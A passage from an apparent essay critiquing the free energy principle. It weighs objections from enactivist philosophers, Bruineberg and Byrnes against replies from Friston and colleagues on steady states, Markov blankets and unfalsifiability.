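In a 2022 paper, Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer objected to the other main assumption, that the system has a steady state, whose statistics never change. The paper describes tensions between the principle and enactive theories, which explain mind through an organism's active engagement with its world. They argued that living things are historical, meaning that what an organism does now can change which variables matter to it later, and even the rules by which it and its surroundings interact. A caterpillar that becomes a moth, for example, doesn't return to a fixed set of characteristic states.

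Defenders of the principle have partial answers. Friston and colleagues require the density to stay constant only over the timescale on which the thing exists, so a bacterium needs a steady state only for minutes or hours. They treat learning as the motion of very slow states, which follow the same equations as the fast ones. Their version based on histories does not require a steady state. None of these answers helps if the list of variables itself changes, because the derivation must fix that list at the start.

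The objection matters for step 5, the claim that the environment keeps changing until the agent's model is out of date. If the changes recur, like the seasons, one can count them as slow external states and include them in the steady state. If they are new, the system as a whole has no steady state. The version of the principle that relies on a steady state then doesn't apply, so it can't be used to show that an agent must keep learning to survive unprecedented change.

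### Whose model is it?

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the literature uses the term "Markov blanket" for two different things. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a property of a statistical model. A modeller can use them to determine which variables to ignore when estimating another one. Bruineberg and colleagues call these Pearl blankets, and they use the name Friston blankets for supposed physical boundaries that separate an agent from its world. The mathematics supports claims about Pearl blankets. Claims about Friston blankets also require two philosophical assumptions that no theorem proves: that the variables in the model correspond to real parts of the world, and that the boundary between them is the one that matters. Critics have described treating Pearl blankets as Friston blankets as confusing the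 map with the territory.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, replied that there is no confusion. They argue that a model built with the principle is the scientist's map, and that it shows that some things in the world act like maps themselves. In their June 2025 revision, they claim that anything coupled to another thing has a model of it in a "very trivial sense", namely that its state can serve as an estimate of the other's statistics. They consider it indisputable that a system that estimates statistics in this way holds probabilistic beliefs, whether or not one likes the word. They also make the much bolder claim that describing a thing as a modeller of its environment gives the best possible model of that thing.

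In the companion paper from the same month, Friston and colleagues are more cautious. They call inference a "useful explanatory fiction" and say that a thing can conform to the principle without literally performing inference. They also distinguish two models that readers often confuse. The *generative model* is the scientist's probability distribution over all the states, inside and outside. The internal states encode, or appear to an observer to encode, only the belief q about the outside states. Friston and colleagues say that the principle does not assume the brain contains a generative model.

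This largely answers Bruineberg's objection, but it removes support that edbs's argument needs. On this account, step 4 is true of a huge range of things, including rooms, and the time lag plays no part in it. Step 5 no longer applies if the generative model is the scientist's description, because such a model can't go out of date inside the agent and kill it. Friston and colleagues do say that a particle which stops modelling its environment in a particular way must have ceased to exist with the average that the synchronisation map was built for. But this follows from how they construct the map. If the room gets thicker insulation, a new factor replaces the old factor of 4, but the room still exists.

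### The charge of emptiness

Steven Byrnes, who raised the objection about the uniform environment, argues in a separate LessWrong post that the free energy principle is an unfalsifiable tautology and a poor starting point for understanding brains. For instance, a feedback controller is easier to understand as a feedback controller than as a system making inferences.

In 2022, Friston and colleagues conceded that the principle is "(almost) tautological" and that, as a mathematical statement, it can't be falsified. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which physicists can use to calculate the path of a particular ball, though it doesn't explain how to throw one. Likewise, they argue, evidence could refute a specific generative model.

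The comparison is fair, and it means that the testable claims are in the particular model. For example, Friston and colleagues simulated eight identical cells that started in the same place. They gave every cell a model of a target body with a head, a trunk and a tail, and let each one sense its own position and the chemical signals around it. As the cells reduced their free energy, they spread out, took on different types and formed the body. The simulation shows that cells designed this way can assemble themselves. It didn't test whether cells without such sensors could also form a body, and we would need experiments on embryos to learn whether real ones work like this.
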